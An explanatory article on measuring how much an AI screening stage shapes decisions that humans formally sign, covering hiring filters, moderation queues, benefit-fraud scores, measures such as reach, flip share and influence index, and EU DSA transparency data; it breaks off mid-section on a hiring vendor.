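# Measuring how much decision power AI screening holds when humans formally decide

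## How a screening stage can settle a decision that a person signs

Many organisations now run cases such as job applications, reported social media posts and benefit claims through an AI system before any person looks at them. This step, the *screening stage*, filters, ranks, scores or summarises the cases. A person then decides, and the *formal decider* is the person whose name or approval makes the decision official. Nobody can tell from the signature alone how much of the outcome the screening stage had already settled, which makes its influence hard to measure.

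Suppose an employer has one vacancy and 1,000 applicants. An AI system processes all the applications and passes 50 to a recruiter, who reads them and hires one person. She signs the offer letter, and she will have to explain the choice if a rejected applicant complains, but she chose among only 50 people. The other 950 are *discarded cases*, which the screening stage removed without any person opening their files.

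The paperwork for this hire would look the same however much the AI had settled. The applicant she would have liked best may have been among the 950. Perhaps only one of the 50 could do the job, so reading the other 49 was a formality. Or the 50 may have arrived as a ranked list, and she stopped reading carefully after the first ten. The AI may also have settled very little, because the man she hired was so clearly the strongest that any sensible way of picking 50 would have included him, and she would have noticed him anywhere on the list.

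*Decision power* is how much the final outcome would have differed if the screening stage had given a different output. Because that different output never occurred, examining the one actual hire cannot reveal it.

### What the AI step does to the person's choice

Filtering removes options, because the recruiter cannot hire someone she never hears of, however carefully she reviews the 50. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) uses an older scheme from human-factors research, by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, that separates four jobs automation can do: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying the decision out. If the employer's software also emails the rejections, it does all four for the 950, while leaving the final selection and the offer to the recruiter for the 50.

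Screening software can settle a decision by ranking a case so low that no reviewer reaches it. Suppose a platform receives 20,000 reports of abusive posts a day and has enough moderators to check 4,000. Software sorts the reports by predicted severity. Moderators could in principle open any report, but a threatening message that the software rates as mild sits at position 15,000 and stays online without anyone having decided that it should. If the platform had enough moderators to clear the queue every day, the same ordering would determine only how long each report waits.

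When a system provides a score or a recommendation, the person deciding has the whole case in front of her and also a suggested answer. Suppose a caseworker opens a housing benefit claim with a fraud-risk score of 82 out of 100. She can disregard the score, but people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses this effect, known as anchoring. Office rules matter as much as psychology. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) contrasts two arrangements. In one, staff can question a system's recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In the other, the same recommendations become default assignments that employees must justify overriding. The benefits agency could likewise let caseworkers weigh the score as they see fit, or require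 a written reason whenever they pay a claim with a high score. Requiring a reason makes it more work to disagree with the same score.

An AI summary can settle a decision by leaving out a fact, even if it recommends nothing. Suppose a caseworker reads a one-page AI summary of a claimant's 60-page file. The summary mentions a missed appointment but not that the claimant was in hospital that day, and the caseworker stops the payment. She used her own judgement, but to notice the omission she would have had to open the file, which the summary was meant to spare her. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) lists this compression, along with the triage of incoming cases, among the things that make AI attractive to managers, and notes that it shapes what reaches them.

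Commercial products tend to do several of these things together. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, examined a commercial recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. The tool drops applicants who fail mandatory requirements, interviews the rest by chat, scores their answers and produces a ranked list with the scores. Human evaluators score a minority of applicants instead, and the recruiter can't tell from the list which ones. It can therefore be necessary to check which scores came from the AI.

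### Formal and real authority

Economists studied a version of this problem long before screening was automated. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a subordinate investigates possible projects and proposes one to his boss. She can always overrule him, and she chooses how much effort to put into learning about the projects herself. If she learns what each would bring, she picks her favourite without needing his proposal. If she learns nothing, she approves what he proposes, because choosing blindly could leave her with something worse.

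If the boss informs herself with probability *E* and the subordinate informs himself with probability *e*, the subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. For example, if the boss informs herself 20 per cent of the time and the subordinate does so 90 per cent of the time, she keeps every formal right but he has real control over 72 per cent of decisions.

The boss has good reason to rubber-stamp. In the model, her subordinate's favourite project brings her, on average, some fraction of what her own favourite would, and as long as that fraction is above zero, approving his proposal is better for her than doing nothing. But Aghion and Tirole observe that a boss who oversees too many activities has little time to learn about each, and ends up endorsing many projects that she would have turned down if she were better informed. A recruiter with 50 files and one free afternoon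 is in much the same position.

Park applies the distinction directly to AI, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the sign-off. Aghion and Tirole's model doesn't fit screening exactly, because a filter leaves the recruiter with less control than the model leaves the boss. Once informed, the boss knows about all the projects, including any that the subordinate kept quiet about. The recruiter can study her 50 files as long as she likes and still learn nothing about the 950 that were screened out.

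The subordinate in the model also wants things for himself, such as perks or a better career. A screening system's scoring rule can favour qualities that the recruiter does not care about even if the system wants nothing, and the effect on her is similar. But somebody wrote or bought that rule. Park is concerned with commercial language models, whose vendors fix the range of possible recommendations during training. A customer can adjust the instructions but cannot widen that range. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* similarly argues that outputs can gain authority through an organisation's rules even if the system does not hold authority as a person in a role does. The power of a screening stage therefore means what its output changes. Power in the everyday sense may lie with the vendor, or with the manager who set the cut-off at 50.

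Political scientists call this agenda-setting. A committee chair decides which proposals come to a vote, and the members can only approve or reject them, but their votes may not keep the chair in check. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three voters and four policies, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, which the chair prefers in that order. Policy *z* is the starting point. One majority prefers *y* to *z*, a different majority prefers *x* to *y*, and yet another prefers *w* to *x*. So the chair proposes *y*, then *x*, then *w*, and wins each vote. She ends up with her favourite policy, even though all three voters prefer *z* to *w*.

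McKelvey pointed out in 1976 that this works on voters who consider each vote on its own. Ali and colleagues prove that it also works on voters who look ahead, provided that the chair can adapt her proposals as the votes come in, that there are enough rounds, and that for every policy except her favourite there is another which both she and a majority prefer. A committee's majority preferences can form a cycle, but a lone recruiter's settled preferences do not, so this manoeuvre would fail on her. The gatekeeping still carries over to her case, because deciding which options come up gives much more power than accepting or rejecting them.

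### The human in the loop

Lawmakers often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring or encouraging a "human in the loop". In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define this as an individual involved in one particular algorithmic decision, as distinct from a human "on the loop", who oversees the process, and from systems that run with no human involvement. They call this definition problematic but use it because most regulators think that way. Mitchell and colleagues define the term more broadly, as an approach in which people take part in a system's operation by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. According to *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), set-ups given this name range from trivial monitoring, through a single action at the endpoint, to involved interaction.

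The hiring pipeline has a human in the loop for the vacancy, since a recruiter made the appointment, but not for 950 of the 1,000 applicants. Under Zheng and colleagues' stricter test, approval is substantive only when the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and genuinely override or escalate a recommendation. The recruiter may be able to do all that for the other 50 applicants. To do it for the 950, she would need access to the rejected applications and time to review some of them.

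Even when the person signing sees everything, she may lean on the AI too heavily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It leads people to miss problems that a system fails to flag and to act on wrong advice. The report finds evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and adds that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result.

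*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), following a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, measures automation bias by counting the cases in which a person first had the right answer and then switched to the system's wrong one. This is a clear measure of one harm, but it is much narrower than decision power. It leaves out an applicant the recruiter never saw, because the recruiter had no answer to switch from. It also leaves out a caseworker who corrects her own mistake because of an AI score, even though the score changed the outcome. *Deference*, which means that a person follows an AI output she would have rejected if judging alone, includes both the caseworker's correction and the harmful switches, but still leaves out the applicant nobody saw.

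### Influence, accuracy and the choice of baseline

How much decision power a screening stage holds has little to do with how good its choices are. A stage that picks out the 50 best applicants holds a great deal of power if the recruiter follows its ranking. It would hold almost none if its ranking were hopeless and she ignored it.

Accuracy may even increase a screening tool's influence on the decision. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with automation that was constantly highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Some of that difference may be due to the steadiness of the accuracy rather than its level. Either way, when a tool is nearly always right, people can come to trust it enough to let its rare mistakes through.

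The more accurate party does not always get the decision, either. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation that must give a decision to either a person or an AI. The AI's choices are closer to what the organisation wants, but the person needs a reason to put in effort. When the organisation wants that effort, it is more likely to leave the decision with the person and to spend less on making the AI reliable.

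Decision power depends on whether the outcome would have differed had the screening stage given a different output, but this definition doesn't specify which different output. An investigator therefore has to name a *baseline* to compare the screening stage with before measuring anything. If the baseline is no screening, the recruiter reads all 1,000 applications, and every change that came from narrowing the field is attributed to the AI. But an employer may have bought the tool because nobody has time to read 1,000 applications. If the recruiter can read only 50 with or without AI, the useful comparison is between the AI's 50 and another 50 chosen at random, by an old keyword filter, or by a junior colleague skimming the pile. The AI might make a large difference compared with random selection and hardly any compared with a keyword filter that selects mostly the same CVs.

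The municipality's recruitment tool makes the point with a real process. Before any AI, a recruiter and a hiring manager each scored the applicants on a four-grade scale and then met to agree a shortlist. Brännström and colleagues work out three ways of fitting the tool in:

| Where the tool goes | What it replaces | What people still do before the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Intake only | Application handling and the check on mandatory requirements | Score everyone who passes the check, then meet |
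| Assessment | The two people's own scores as well | Meet, with the AI ranking in front of them |
| Full integration | The shortlisting meeting too | Nothing; applicants below a threshold drop out unseen |

The tool is identical in all three rows, so testing it on its own would give the same accuracy for each. Its influence on the outcome grows from row to row because it displaces more human judgment. In the middle arrangement, Brännström and colleagues expect the ranking to anchor the discussion, since accepting it takes no effort and overriding it means going through each candidate's detailed scores. This prediction is based on interviews and documents. The municipality had not installed anything yet, so there were no decisions to observe. The exclusion in the last row follows from the layout of the process and doesn't depend on such a prediction.

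Testing the prediction later would require a record of how the meeting chose people before it had the tool. The municipality did not formally record its grounds for shortlisting, so the only remaining evidence is the rough scores and any notes the participants kept for themselves.

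## Definitions and formulas for decision power

After choosing a baseline to compare the screening stage with, an investigator has to decide what to count. Two reasonable choices can give almost opposite answers for the same office. The simplest method only requires counting files.

### Reach

*Reach* is the share of all cases that a person examines before the outcome becomes final:

reach = cases a person examines ÷ all cases

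The recruiter who reads 50 of 1,000 applications has a reach of 5 per cent. The moderators who can check 4,000 of 20,000 reports a day have a reach of 20 per cent.

Reach can make the software's influence look larger or smaller than it is. Suppose the job requires a driving licence and none of the 950 discarded applicants has one. A recruiter who read every file would have rejected the same people, so the filter changed nothing, although reach is only 5 per cent. A caseworker who opens every claim for ten seconds and approves whatever the software proposes has a reach of 100 per cent but almost no effect on the outcomes. Reach also depends on what counts as examining a case. Caseworkers who read an AI summary of every claim but never open a file have a reach of 100 per cent if reading the summary counts, and zero otherwise.

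### The recommendation effect

When people do see the cases, an investigator can ask how much their choices move with the AI's advice:

recommendation effect = *p*₁ − *p*₀

Here *p*₁ is the chance that people choose option A when the AI recommends A, and *p*₀ is the chance that they choose A when the AI recommends B. Suppose caseworkers stop payment on 70 per cent of the claims where the software recommends stopping it, and on 40 per cent of the claims where it recommends paying. The recommendation effect is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30, or 30 percentage points.

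This subtraction measures the effect of the recommendation only if the two sets of claims are alike. In ordinary use they aren't, because the software recommends stopping the more suspicious claims, and caseworkers would stop more of those even without advice. Experimenters therefore set the recommendation themselves.

Even a well-run experiment measures an average effect, in which opposite effects cancel out. Suppose most caseworkers follow the software, but a few have seen so many false alarms that a recommendation to stop a payment makes them more inclined to pay. If the advice changes the decision to match the recommendation in 20 of every 100 claims, and changes it to the opposite in another 20, the recommendation effect is zero, even though the advice determined the outcome of 40 claims.

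### The flip share and its bounds

The *flip share* counts those 40. It is the share of individual cases whose outcome would change if the AI output changed. To see how it relates to *p*₁ and *p*₀, divide the claims into four groups. Caseworkers would stop the payment on some claims whatever the software recommended (share *s*) and continue it on others whatever the software recommended (share *c*). On the rest they would either follow the software (share *f*) or do the opposite of what it recommended (share *d*). Then:

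*p*₁ = *s* + *f*

*p*₀ = *s* + *d*

recommendation effect = *f* − *d*

flip share = *f* + *d*

An experiment reveals *p*₁ and *p*₀ but not the four separate shares, so it can only put limits on the flip share:

|*p*₁ − *p*₀| ≤ flip share ≤ the smaller of *p*₁ + *p*₀ and 2 − *p*₁ − *p*₀

The lower limit holds because the flip share, *f* + *d*, cannot be smaller than the gap between *f* and *d*. The upper limit holds because *p*₁ and *p*₀ add up to *f* + *d* + 2*s*, and the two chances of paying add up to *f* + *d* + 2*c*. Both sums are at least as large as the flip share.

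With rates of 70 and 40 per cent, the flip share lies between 0.30 and 0.90. At the lower bound, caseworkers follow the recommendation on 30 per cent of claims and would decide the other 70 per cent the same way whatever the software recommended. At the upper bound, they follow it on 60 per cent of claims and do the opposite on 30 per cent.

A bigger experiment would not narrow the range, because each claim gets only one recommendation and nobody observes what would have happened under the other. Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that, except in special cases, even unlimited experimental data cannot determine the fraction of people a change harms. In his example, half the users shown the old version of a website click, and so do half of those shown the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have reversed every user's choice. The same reasoning, applied to changes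 in both directions, gives the limits on the flip share.

Kallus shows that the limits on the flip share tighten when the investigator calculates them separately for groups of similar cases and then averages them. Suppose half the claims have incomplete paperwork. Caseworkers stop 95 per cent of these when the software recommends stopping and 75 per cent when it recommends paying, so the flip share in this group is between 0.20 and 0.30. For claims with complete paperwork, the rates are 45 and 5 per cent, and the flip share is between 0.40 and 0.50. The overall rates are still 70 and 40 per cent, but the overall flip share must now lie between 0.30 and 0.40.

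*When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) contains an invented example from cancer screening, in which the baseline is a clinician reading the image without AI. The AI changes her conclusion in 19.5 of every 100 cases, so the flip share is 19.5 per cent. In 9.5 per cent of cases she reports a cancer she would otherwise not have reported, and in 10 per cent she does not report one she otherwise would have. The share of patients she reports as having cancer therefore falls slightly, from 32.5 to 32 per cent. From those two totals alone, an investigator could conclude only that the flip share was between 0.5 and 64.5 per cent.

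Asking the clinician afterwards would not fill the gap. Lehner and Yeo expect experts to overestimate how often they would have been right alone, particularly once they know the answer. Reviews of individual cases have a different bias, because hospitals investigate missed cancers but seldom correct diagnoses. In the invented example, the AI makes the decision worse in 41 per cent of the changed cases, but these would make up 93 per cent of the changed cases that a later review found.

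### Measuring a filter

None of this fits the recruiter's filter very well, since she never responds to an AI output about the 950. One tempting alternative is to measure how much of the narrowing each party does. Halving a field of candidates takes one bit of information, so going from 1,000 applicants to one hire takes log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits:

filter: log₂(1,000 ÷ 50) = 4.3 bits

recruiter: log₂(50) = 5.6 bits

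On this count the filter does 43 per cent of the selecting. The calculation is only an illustration and does not measure decision power, because two filters can each supply 4.3 bits and change very different numbers of hires. A filter that always keeps the applicant whom the recruiter would have chosen from all 1,000 changes no hires, provided she would still choose that person from the shorter list. A lottery that picks 50 names keeps her first choice only 5 per cent of the time, so it changes the hire in 95 per cent of vacancies.

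What matters is whether her own choice from the full pool is on the shortlist. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, study a close relative of this problem, in which software narrows the possible answers to a question, such as a set of diagnoses, and an expert must choose from what is left. They count only harm, meaning that the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. They assume that shortening a list never turns a right answer into a wrong one as long as the right answer stays on it. It follows that the system does harm exactly when two things are true together:

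harm = the person alone chooses the right answer, and the shortlist leaves it out

Both parts can come from decisions people make without the system, which makes the measure practical. For hiring, the recruiter's own choice takes the place of the right answer. An employer could have a recruiter choose from the full pool for 40 vacancies while the filter runs without showing her its results. If the filter's list omits her choice for 12 of those vacancies, the filter would have changed at least 30 per cent of the hires.

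We say "at least" because the assumption may fail. A recruiter who has read 1,000 CVs may overlook somebody she would have noticed among 50, in which case the filter changes whom she hires even though her original choice is on the list. Straitouri and colleagues call their assumption natural but concede that it can't be verified, because nobody can observe the same person deciding the same case both ways. A weaker assumption, which experiments can test, gives only a range for the average harm.

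### The human share of the uncertainty

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, approach the problem from the human side. They ask how much of the variation in outcomes remains unexplained once the analyst knows everything the automation did. Their formula uses entropy, a measure in bits of how unpredictable something is:

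*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*)

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*₁…*Y*ₘ, *Y*ₐ, *Y*ₛ) ÷ *H*(*Z*)

*Z* is the action finally taken. *Y*₁ to *Y*ₘ are the pieces of information that the automation collects, *Y*ₐ is its analysis and *Y*ₛ is the action it selects. The vertical bar means "given", so the numerator is the uncertainty about *Z* that remains when all of these are known. When the automation only sorts cases into two classes and a person makes the final decision, the formula simplifies to *H*(*Z* | *Y*) ÷ *H*(*Z*), where *Y* is the classification. A result of 1 means the person has full responsibility for the outcome, and 0 means she has none.

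Suppose software flags half of all claims, and caseworkers stop the payment on 90 per cent of flagged claims and 10 per cent of the others. Overall they stop half, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. Knowing whether a claim was flagged leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the human share is 47 per cent. With the earlier rates of 70 and 40 per cent, the human share is 93 per cent, but the software still matters because changing the recommendation changes at least 30 per cent of the outcomes.

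The formula requires the whole system to behave steadily over time and the analyst to know or estimate the probabilities involved. Douer and Meyer apply it to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the decision to fire to an operator. For this calculation, they also assume an idealised operator who is perfectly rational, knows how good the automation is, agrees with its designers about how bad each mistake is, and has information of her own that is independent of the automation's, given the object's true nature.

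Under these conditions, her share falls below 20 per cent once the automation is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects. If the two are equally good, her share is 40 to 60 per cent when both are accurate and 60 to 80 per cent when both are poor, since she has little reason to rely on weak automation. Her share also rises when her values differ from the automation's. With automation three times as sensitive as she is, her share is under 10 per cent when the two use similar thresholds for firing, but 40 to 50 per cent when the thresholds differ more than tenfold. In this model, her share is the same whether she must approve each engagement or may only halt it.

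The measure fails in two extreme cases. A caseworker who tosses a coin for every claim scores 100 per cent, because the software cannot predict the coin. A careful caseworker who never looks at the flag but always reaches the same conclusion as the software scores zero, because the formula is based on how often outputs and outcomes occur together and does not distinguish following the software from independently agreeing with it.

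*Resp* is an average over many decisions. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) adds two measures for a single past event, one of the person's unique contribution to the information behind the decision and one of how reasonable her action was. Experiments in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) compared the model's values with how responsible people felt. Those feelings did not depend mainly on how much the person had actually contributed, which is a reason not to replace measurement with a questionnaire.

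### Comparing a first answer with the final one

To tell whether a person followed the AI or already agreed with it, investigators need a record of her judgement before she saw its output. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) bases its measures on such a record. The most common statistic in the field, the percentage of final decisions that match the AI, does not account for this first judgement. Neither does the override rate when investigators compute it from final decisions alone.

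Their *dominance strength* is the number of answers that people change after seeing the AI, divided by the number of recommendations. *Deference strength* counts only changes that end in agreement with the AI. The *influence index* compares agreement before and after:

influence index = IRR(final decision, AI) − IRR(first judgement, AI)

IRR stands for inter-rater reliability, a measure of agreement that discounts matches due to chance. Suppose the software and the caseworker each choose stopping and paying equally often, so chance alone would produce 50 per cent agreement. If her first judgements match the software on 70 per cent of claims and her final ones on 80 per cent, the chance-adjusted figures are 0.4 and 0.6, and the index is 0.2.

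Campagner and colleagues applied the measures to four studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final one:

| Study | Final agreement with the AI | Answers changed | Changed to match the AI | Influence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | 81% | 8% | 7% | 0.13 |
| X-ray | 72% | 24% | 19% | 0.27 |
| ECG | 79% | 10% | 10% | 0.18 |
| MRI | 71% | 6% | 3% | 0.00 |

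Agreement is a poor guide to influence here. The X-ray and MRI studies have almost the same agreement, but the X-ray study has the highest index and the MRI study shows no influence. In the MRI study, the radiologists and the simulated AI would often agree anyway because both were usually right. The 12 radiologists were right 79 per cent of the time on their own, and the AI was right 80 per cent of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, a radiologist and the AI would agree on about 67 per cent of yes-or-no questions without any influence. The X-ray figure deserves some caution because it comes from seven orthopaedists reading 12 images each.

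A further measure, *appropriate influence*, concerns whether people responded well to the advice:

appropriate influence = 1 − (1 − *A*) ÷ (1 − *E*[*A*])

*A* is the share of recommendations that people handled appropriately, and *E*[*A*] is the share expected by chance. The score measures how well people used the advice, not how much power the AI held, and it is hard to interpret. The X-ray clinicians' odds of being right doubled after the advice, yet they scored −0.22. One reason may be that when the clinician and the AI were both right from the start, the case counts as a success only if the clinician's confidence went up.

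For decisions that are numbers, such as a score out of 100, researchers have long used the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = |final − first| ÷ |advice − first|

If a hiring manager first gives an applicant 50, sees an AI score of 80 and settles on 65, she has moved halfway toward the AI's score, so the weight is 0.5. The formula fails when her first score equals the AI's, because it divides by zero.

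None of these measures is standard. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should and found the measures fragmented. Twenty of the experiments recorded a person's first answer before showing the AI's, but offices rarely work that way. A caseworker usually sees the fraud score as soon as she opens the claim. Making her record a first answer would also change the reliance being measured, since people may stick to a view they have put on record. And if nobody saw an applicant, there is no first human judgement to compare with the AI's.

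### Tracing which steps reach an outcome

Brännström and colleagues draw a municipality's recruitment process as a network of information stores, such as a CV or a score, connected by the steps that turn one into another. To find out who decided an outcome, they trace back from it and collect every upstream step. Each selection step splits the applicants into those who proceed and those who don't, and the upstream steps can differ between the two groups.

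If the tool handles only intake, no AI ranking lies upstream of an applicant's rejection at the shortlisting stage. If it replaces the first round of scoring, both the AI ranking and the selection meeting lie upstream. Under full integration, every upstream step belongs to the vendor's tool. Brännström and colleagues conclude that AI judgement alone excludes these applicants, which is slightly too strong because the vendor has human evaluators. It is safer to conclude that nobody at the municipality judged them. People at the municipality did help to write the interview template, so they influenced the rejections in general without considering any particular applicant.

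The same diagram shows which questions an official could answer later. For example, a recruiter might be asked whether a given applicant meets the criteria. She can answer fully before the tool is introduced or when it handles only intake, partly when it does the scoring, and not at all under full integration if the applicant is below the threshold.

Tracing needs no experiment or case data, so it is useful before an organisation buys anything. But it shows only that a path exists. The diagram looks the same whether a selection meeting overturns half the AI's ranking or never changes a name. Real processes can also differ from the diagram. Brännström and colleagues imagine a hiring manager who lets his friends through by a route that isn't on the diagram, though they seem to have passed the selection meeting.

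### Several stages, and why credit need not sum to one

When a system filters, ranks and summarises applicants in turn, each step increases its decision power. Suppose the applicant whom the recruiter would have chosen from the full pool passes the filter in 80 per cent of vacancies. In 70 per cent of those vacancies, the applicant also ranks among the ten whose files she reads carefully, and in 90 per cent of these, the AI summary does not change her preference. The applicant passes all three steps with probability 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504, so the AI changes about half the hires. Adding the losses of 20, 30 and 10 per cent would give 60 per cent, which is too high because the later losses apply only to applicants who passed the earlier steps.

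Dividing that half among the steps is harder. Suppose an applicant gets the job only if the filter passes her and the summary is favourable. If she is hired, reversing either result would cost her the job, so each step seems to account for the whole outcome and the credit adds up to two. If the filter rejects her and the summary is unfavourable, correcting only one would not get her hired, so each step gets zero credit, even though correcting both would.

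The same difficulty arises when several people decide together. Douer and Meyer describe an older measure that gives each participant a responsibility of 1 ÷ (*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes that would make that participant's action decisive. If a panel of three decides by majority and all three vote to hire, one member would have to switch before either of the other votes became decisive. Each member's responsibility is therefore one half, and the panel's total is one and a half.

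Some rules for dividing an effect force the shares to add up to the total. The best known is the Shapley value, which averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could join. It gives the filter and the summary half each. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) uses it to divide an effect among people and AI systems that act in turn, and includes among its axioms that the shares must add up to the total. A figure such as "the AI contributed 50 per cent" may therefore depend as much on the rule as on the process.

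In the main example from Triantafyllou and colleagues, a simulated clinician and AI treat a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI's recommendation at the tenth step, the treatment would have succeeded with a probability of about 0.82. The researchers attribute 0.374 of this to what the clinician and the AI would have done afterwards and 0.446 to changes in the patient's condition. They calculate the first part by changing only the later actions. They calculate the second in reverse, as the effect that would vanish if the patient's condition had not responded. If they instead changed the patient's condition while holding the later actions fixed, the two parts might not add up to the total. Screening has the same structure, since a different shortlist also changes whom the recruiter interviews and what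 she learns from them.

### What changes with the baseline

The recommendation effect compares one AI output with another, not with having no AI. Suppose caseworkers stop 65 per cent of claims without the software, 70 per cent when it recommends stopping and 40 per cent when it recommends paying. A recommendation to stop then raises the rate by 5 percentage points and a recommendation to pay lowers it by 25, so most of the 30-point effect comes from recommendations to pay.

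"No AI" is not a single baseline either, because using a tool changes the people who use it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects to deal with this. They define them for results such as patients' health, but the same subtractions work for decisions. Suppose caseworkers who have never used the software stop 40 per cent of a certain kind of claim. They stop 50 per cent on the first day they see its advice and 65 per cent after six months with it. If the agency then switches it off, they stop 48 per cent. This gives:

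global effect (always with AI, against never) = 65 − 40 = 25 points

immediate effect (first use, against never) = 50 − 40 = 10 points

habituation effect (long use, against first use) = 65 − 50 = 15 points

skilling effect (AI withdrawn after long use, against never) = 48 − 40 = 8 points

The global effect equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect. A one-day trial would measure only the immediate effect, 10 points here, and miss the larger habituation effect. Switching the software off for a day after six months would also understate its influence, at 65 − 48 = 17 points, because the caseworkers would still follow some of the patterns they had picked up from it. Of the 274 randomised trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with such changes in behaviour.

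| Measure | Data needed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Counts of all cases and of those a person examined | Whether the person's examination, or its absence, changed anything |
| Recommendation effect | Decisions on comparable cases with the AI's advice varied | Effects in opposite directions; cases nobody sees; the comparison with no AI |
| Flip share | The same, plus details of the cases to narrow the limits | An exact value, in nearly all situations |
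| Selection in bits | Size of the pool and of the shortlist | Whether the filter removed anyone the recruiter would have chosen |
| Own choice missing from the shortlist | Choices from the full pool, with the filter running silently | Changes caused by the shorter list itself |
| Human share of uncertainty (Douer and Meyer) | Probabilities of AI outputs and final actions in a steady process | The difference between following the AI and agreeing with it |
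| Influence index (Campagner and colleagues) | A first judgement, the AI output and the final decision | Cases nobody sees; changes in opposite directions; any effect of recording the first judgement |
| Tracing of paths (Brännström and colleagues) | An accurate description of the process | How much weight each step carries |
| Global, immediate, habituation and skilling effects (Wang and Baiocchi) | Decisions by people with different histories of using the AI | Which individual cases changed |

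## Counts of how much a person ever sees

Platforms, software vendors and AI companies publish figures that look like the two numbers used to calculate reach but often count something slightly different. Reach also depends heavily on which total an analyst divides by.

Suppose software checks 10 million posts a day on a social media platform and flags 100,000. It removes 90,000 itself and sends the other 10,000 to moderators, who remove half. The moderators have examined 10 per cent of the flagged posts, 0.1 per cent of all posts, and about 5 per cent of the removed posts (5,000 of 95,000).

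### Content moderation

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to write a *statement of reasons* explaining each restriction they place on a post or an account. They must send the statement, without undue delay, to a public database that the European Commission manages. *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls the database revolutionary compared with older transparency reports and audits, because it covers every decision individually and anybody can analyse the raw data.

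Two of the database's fields concern automation. One records whether software detected the content. In the other, the platform marks the decision as fully, partially or not automated. Estimating reach from the second field would mean assuming that a person examined every case not marked as fully automated.

That assumption is unsafe, because *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), an early audit of social media platforms' submissions, found that platforms interpreted both fields differently. The official guidance defines a fully automated decision as one where "the entire decision-process was carried out without human intervention", but the audit found no definition of the decision process. Suppose a moderator judged a video to be terrorist propaganda, and software then removed 5,000 copies of it. One platform could report those removals as fully automated because nobody looked at the copies,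 while another could report them as partially automated because a person made the original judgement.

Meta's platforms declared heavy use of fully automated decisions in their own transparency reports but none in the database, where they marked most of their decisions as partially automated. Anyone relying on the database alone would have concluded that a person had some part in every decision Meta filed. These were 2023 submissions, and Meta may have changed its practice since.

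The detection flag is no better a guide to reach. Under the guidance, platforms should report how much they used automation to find the content, but the flag allows only yes or no. The audit recommended offering the same three options as for decisions. Even an accurate answer wouldn't show reach, because a moderator may read a post carefully after software has found it.

The database also covers only one of the three totals in the example above. Platforms must submit a statement when they restrict something, so the 95,000 removals would appear in it. The 5,000 posts that moderators examined and left up would be missing, and so would the 9.9 million that the software never flagged. A threatening message that the software wrongly rated as harmless would be among those 9.9 million.

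*Record Sufficiency* (2026) compared the database's 35 fields with ten questions about what the record of a decision should preserve. Every published statement includes the platform's name and whether the decision was automated, and the platform must describe the facts it relied on. No field corresponds to the question of whether anyone could re-derive the decision. An analyst therefore cannot use the database to work out how much the software mattered to a removal by testing whether a different score would have left the post up.

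Comparisons between kinds of content are also unreliable, because platforms file many decisions under a catch-all category. This makes it hard to tell, for example, whether moderators see a larger share of alleged threats than of alleged scams. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) suggests that platforms use the catch-all partly because the other categories overlap and fit some platforms' rules poorly. Part of this evidence comes from a classifier that agreed only modestly with a single human annotator, and the study can't determine how much of the catch-all reporting is due to platforms' reluctance to be specific.

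### Hiring

Evidence about hiring is scarcer because researchers rarely get access to employers' or vendors' records. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data from one vendor, pymetrics, covering 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model then scores every applicant between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 counts as "recommend" and a score below it as "do not recommend".

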